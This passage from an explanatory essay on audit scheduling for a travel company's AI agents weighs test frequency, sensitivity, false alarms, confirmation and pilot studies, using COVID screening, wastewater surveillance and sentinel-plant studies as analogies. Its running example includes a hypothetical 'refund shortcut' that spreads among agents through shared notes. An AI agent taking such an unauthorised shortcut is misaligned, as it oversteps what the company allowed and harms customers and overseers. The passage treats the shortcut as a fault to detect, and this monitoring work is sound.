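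As in the turkey simulations, these averages leave out the faults that a schedule misses. The yearly and quarterly audits have the same 17.5-day delay for the lost requests, although the quarterly audit is four times as likely to find them. The fault's average duration, including the times when nobody finds it, is a more useful measure. If staff repair the fault as soon as a test reveals it, it lasts an average of 33 days with yearly audits, 28 with quarterly ones, 2.8 with the daily check and 1.4 with the mixed schedule.

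In these tables, the deep audits add almost nothing to the daily check. They are worth having because they could find the fault in the visa advice, which testing in English will not reveal. A deep audit gives people time to write new tests, and if each audit had a 20 percent chance of including a question in Portuguese, four audits would have a 59 percent chance of finding the fault. Holding the audits on random dates makes no difference to the chance of finding accidental faults like these four.

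### Frequency against sensitivity

The best-known case for frequent, imperfect tests comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening*, simulated infections in 10,000 people. They compared a test that detects 1,000 copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre with one that needs 100,000. Depending on the test, weekly testing cut total infectiousness by 62 to 66 percent, and testing every 14 days cut it by 45 to 47 percent. The choice of test made little difference because the virus multiplies so fast early in an infection that the less sensitive test turns positive only about a day later.

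They also simulated an outbreak in a population of 20,000, similar to a large university. Weekly screening with either test held infections down, but screening every 14 days left them uncontrolled.

The delay before people got their results mattered more than the choice of test. In one example, a person was tested six days after exposure. An immediate result would have prevented 65 percent of that person's infectiousness, while a result two days later would have prevented 31 percent.

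These findings support the daily check, but only for faults it can detect. In the simulation, every infection peaked at 10 million copies or more, so both tests could eventually detect every one. The cheaper test took longer to detect infections but, unlike the English-only tests, had no permanent blind spot.

*Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* (Paltiel, Zheng and Walensky, 2020) models tests that miss some infections. It simulates an 80-day semester at a college with 5,000 students, ten of whom have the virus at the start. The extra cost in the last column is relative to the next less frequent schedule, or to isolating only students who have symptoms.

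| Screening | Infections, 70% sensitivity | Infections, 90% sensitivity | Extra cost per infection prevented, 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 1,840 | 1,118 | $200 |
| Every 3 days | 379 | 280 | $600 |
| Every 2 days | 243 | 202 | $5,700 |
| Daily | 162 | 149 | $28,400 |

Without screening, 4,970 students caught the virus. Switching to a better test prevented 39 percent of infections in the weekly programme but only 8 percent in the daily one. Frequency had a larger effect: moving from weekly testing to every three days with the poorer test prevented 79 percent. A company that can test only occasionally therefore has more reason to pay for a good test than one that tests every day.

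Frequent testing can also leave considerable risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* considers laboratory workers who handle dangerous pathogens. In that model, one infected worker had a 42 percent chance of starting an outbreak of at least 50 infections. Five tests a week, with a peak sensitivity of 80 percent and a one-day delay before isolation, reduced the chance to 12 percent.

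### False alarms

The daily check is much less attractive if it can raise false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it produces 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alarms a year per measure. If the travel company tracks 50 measures, it gets 183 a year, or 3.5 a week. If false alarms on different measures are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is 40 percent.

Real problems may be rarer than that. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found about 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at another, Chutes. At those rates, even if a daily test with a 1 percent false-positive rate caught every change, only 38 percent of its alarms would be correct at Fireworks and 18 percent at Chutes. Testing one endpoint every hour with the paper's method costs only $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, but someone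 still has to investigate the alarms.

Paltiel and colleagues found the same problem in their simulated college. With daily screening and a 2 percent false-positive rate, an average of 116 students were in isolation, of whom only 21 were infected. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.3 percent cut the number of uninfected students in isolation from 95 to 15.

If alarms arrive faster than staff can investigate them, the queue delays detection. *SARS-CoV-2 screening* modelled this with data from a laboratory in Cambridge, England. Screening prevented more transmission when demand stayed slightly below the laboratory's capacity than when demand exceeded it. If the travel company's staff can investigate three alarms a week and there are 183 false alarms a year, 27 would still be waiting after 12 months, and a new alarm would wait nine weeks.

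### The price of confirmation

One remedy is to confirm each alarm before acting on it, most simply by repeating the same check immediately. If false alarms are independent, the 50 measures together would produce fewer than two confirmed false alarms a year. But a real shared fault would also have to show up twice, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent a day. That would lower the chance of catching the wrong baggage fee from 66 to 25 percent.

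A slower but reliable second test avoids most of that loss. Suppose it takes a day and needs the fault to be still present:

- The chance of confirming the wrong baggage fee is 51 percent, because an alarm on the last of the three daily checks comes too late.
- The average delay for the lost requests rises from 2.8 to 3.8 days.
- The number of agents using the refund shortcut rises from 38 to about 47. If confirmation took three days, the number would nearly double.

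The company could also require two of the 20 agents to show the refund shortcut on the same day before raising an alarm. False alarms for the shortcut would almost disappear, but it would reach about 16 percent of agents on average before the check found it, instead of 4 percent. The one-day confirmation test is clearly better here.

For a spreading fault, the company can act at once and seek confirmation afterwards. Paltiel and colleagues assumed that students with a positive result would move into isolation within eight hours, and that the healthy ones would leave a day later, after a second test. The travel company could likewise stop agents from copying shared notes while staff investigate. A false alarm would then mean a day without new shared notes, which is probably tolerable 3.65 times a year. The pause would be much less tolerable if any of the 50 measures could trigger it.

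### When more frequent checks stop paying

Checking more often has diminishing returns. If the company ran its automated check every 12 hours instead of daily, it would find the lost requests 1.4 days sooner but get 3.65 more false alarms a year per measure. Checking every six hours would save only another 0.7 days and add another 7.3 false alarms. Each doubling of frequency saves half as much time as the one before and adds twice as many false alarms.

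*Optimal sampling frequency and site selection for wastewater and environmental surveillance* (Impalli, Bergland and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off for two connected populations. A disease arrives at a random time and spreads until a wastewater sample detects it. The value of sampling is defined as the expected losses it prevents. This value rises with sampling frequency but can't exceed the value of knowing exactly when the disease arrived. The cost of sampling keeps rising with frequency, so the net gain peaks at a finite frequency.

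False alarms change the best design. With ten samples per testing day and a 2 percent false-positive rate, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one healthy sample tests positive. In the model, a single false positive shuts down both populations unnecessarily. Requiring two positive samples reduces the chance of a false alarm to 1.6 percent, and it lowered total costs when Impalli and colleagues tried it. Requiring three raised costs again in their main example, because real outbreaks went undetected for longer. If false alarms were frequent and shutdowns expensive enough, the cheapest policy was no surveillance.

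They also found that when the two populations mix a lot, it can be cheaper to test one often than to test both less often. This was no longer true in their example once samples had a 2 percent false-positive rate. For the travel company, the finding suggests concentrating tests for the refund shortcut on one group of agents, as long as all the agents share notes freely and false alarms are rare.

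The model probably overstates the value of surveillance, because in the model a disease that isn't monitored infects everyone before anybody reacts. The travel company would at least hear complaints about the lost requests, so it should compare what a new audit schedule would reveal with what it would learn from customers anyway.

The best frequency also depends on how fast the problem spreads. Paltiel and colleagues valued preventing an infection at up to $8,500 in their main scenario, which justified testing every two days. Weekly testing was enough when transmission was slower and fewer infections came from outside, but daily testing was needed when transmission was faster and more infections came from outside.

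### Fixed test prompts as sentinels

Some growers could put plants that show symptoms quickly among their crops and inspect them for early signs of disease. Lovell-Read, Parnell and colleagues simulated this for *Xylella*, a bacterium that kills olive trees, in *Using ‘sentinel’ plants to improve early detection of invasive plant pathogens* (2023). In their model, an infected olive tree takes 452 days on average to show symptoms, while a Madagascan periwinkle takes 49.

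The nearest equivalent in an audit is a fixed set of test prompts that are especially sensitive to change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* finds such prompts by sending each candidate three times and keeping those that don't always produce the same first token. Finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the endpoints tested. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods that use only a model's answers. A changed answer, like a sick periwinkle, is a reason to look more closely.

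Lovell-Read and colleagues found that inspecting only the sentinel plants is not always best. They added 50 periwinkles as sentinels to 1,000 olive trees and had inspectors check 50 plants every 30 days. The best sample contained 17 periwinkles and 33 olive trees, and it reduced the average prevalence at first detection by 16 percent. Inspectors would have learned little new from checking the same 50 periwinkles every month. With only 25 inspections every 150 days, the best sample was all periwinkles, and the reduction was 54 percent.

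Periwinkles also spread the disease, so adding too many does harm. In the 150-day schedule, 200 of them gave a reduction of only 39 percent. Test prompts do not have this drawback, but they can all miss the same fault. Suppose a fault affects 1 percent of the questions that customers ask:

- A fixed set of 100 randomly chosen questions has a 63 percent chance of including an affected one. If it doesn't, repeating the set will never reveal the fault.
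- Asking 100 new questions every day has a 95 percent chance of reaching an affected one within three days.
- Asking 50 fixed questions and 50 new ones each day has an 87 percent chance over the same three days.

Mixing half fixed and half new questions is a sensible compromise. The fixed questions let the company compare today's answers with last month's, and the new ones make the daily check's misses more independent of each other. The 66 percent chance of catching the wrong baggage fee is correct only if those misses are independent.

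### Starting with a dense pilot

So far we have assumed that the travel company knows how long its faults last. A real company usually doesn't, but it could find out by running a dense pilot, checking very often for a limited time and then using the results to choose a longer interval. Mosbah and colleagues recommend a pilot of this kind, with daily surveys for the first two weeks, although they use it to choose a counting period.

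A two-week pilot would be too short for the travel company, because the lost requests last 35 days. Suppose it instead runs its automated check every four hours for 13 weeks. When the check finds a fault, staff use logs to estimate when it began and keep testing until it ends. They should repair a harmful fault immediately, even though they will then learn only the minimum time it would have lasted. The pilot would also measure the false-alarm rate, and would produce about five false alarms per measure if the rate is 1 percent.

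The company can then work out a separate interval for each kind of fault. Seven independent checks, each with a sensitivity of 30 percent, have a 92 percent chance of finding a fault, since 1 − 0.7⁷ = 0.92. To fit seven checks into the life of each fault, the company would test baggage fees about every ten hours and assistance requests every five days.

For the refund shortcut, the pilot has to measure a growth rate instead of a duration. At a growth rate of 0.23 a day, keeping the average share at detection to 1 percent would take 0.23/(0.3 × 0.01) = 77 agent tests a day. If the pilot underestimated the growth rate by half, the company would test only half as many agents as it needed.

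A pilot can't detect faults that don't occur while it is running. If a certain kind of fault happens at random once a year on average, a 13-week pilot has a 78 percent chance of missing it, and a two-week pilot has a 96 percent chance. If no such fault occurs in 13 weeks, the company can be 95 percent confident only that it happens fewer than 12 times a year on average. A pilot would need to last three years to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a once-a-year fault.

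Twelve companies with similar services could collect three years of observations in one quarter by pooling their results. This would help with faults that arise separately at each company, such as errors in price feeds, but much less with faults in a model they all rent. If every pilot ran from February to April, none would include the faults that appear only during the Christmas rush.
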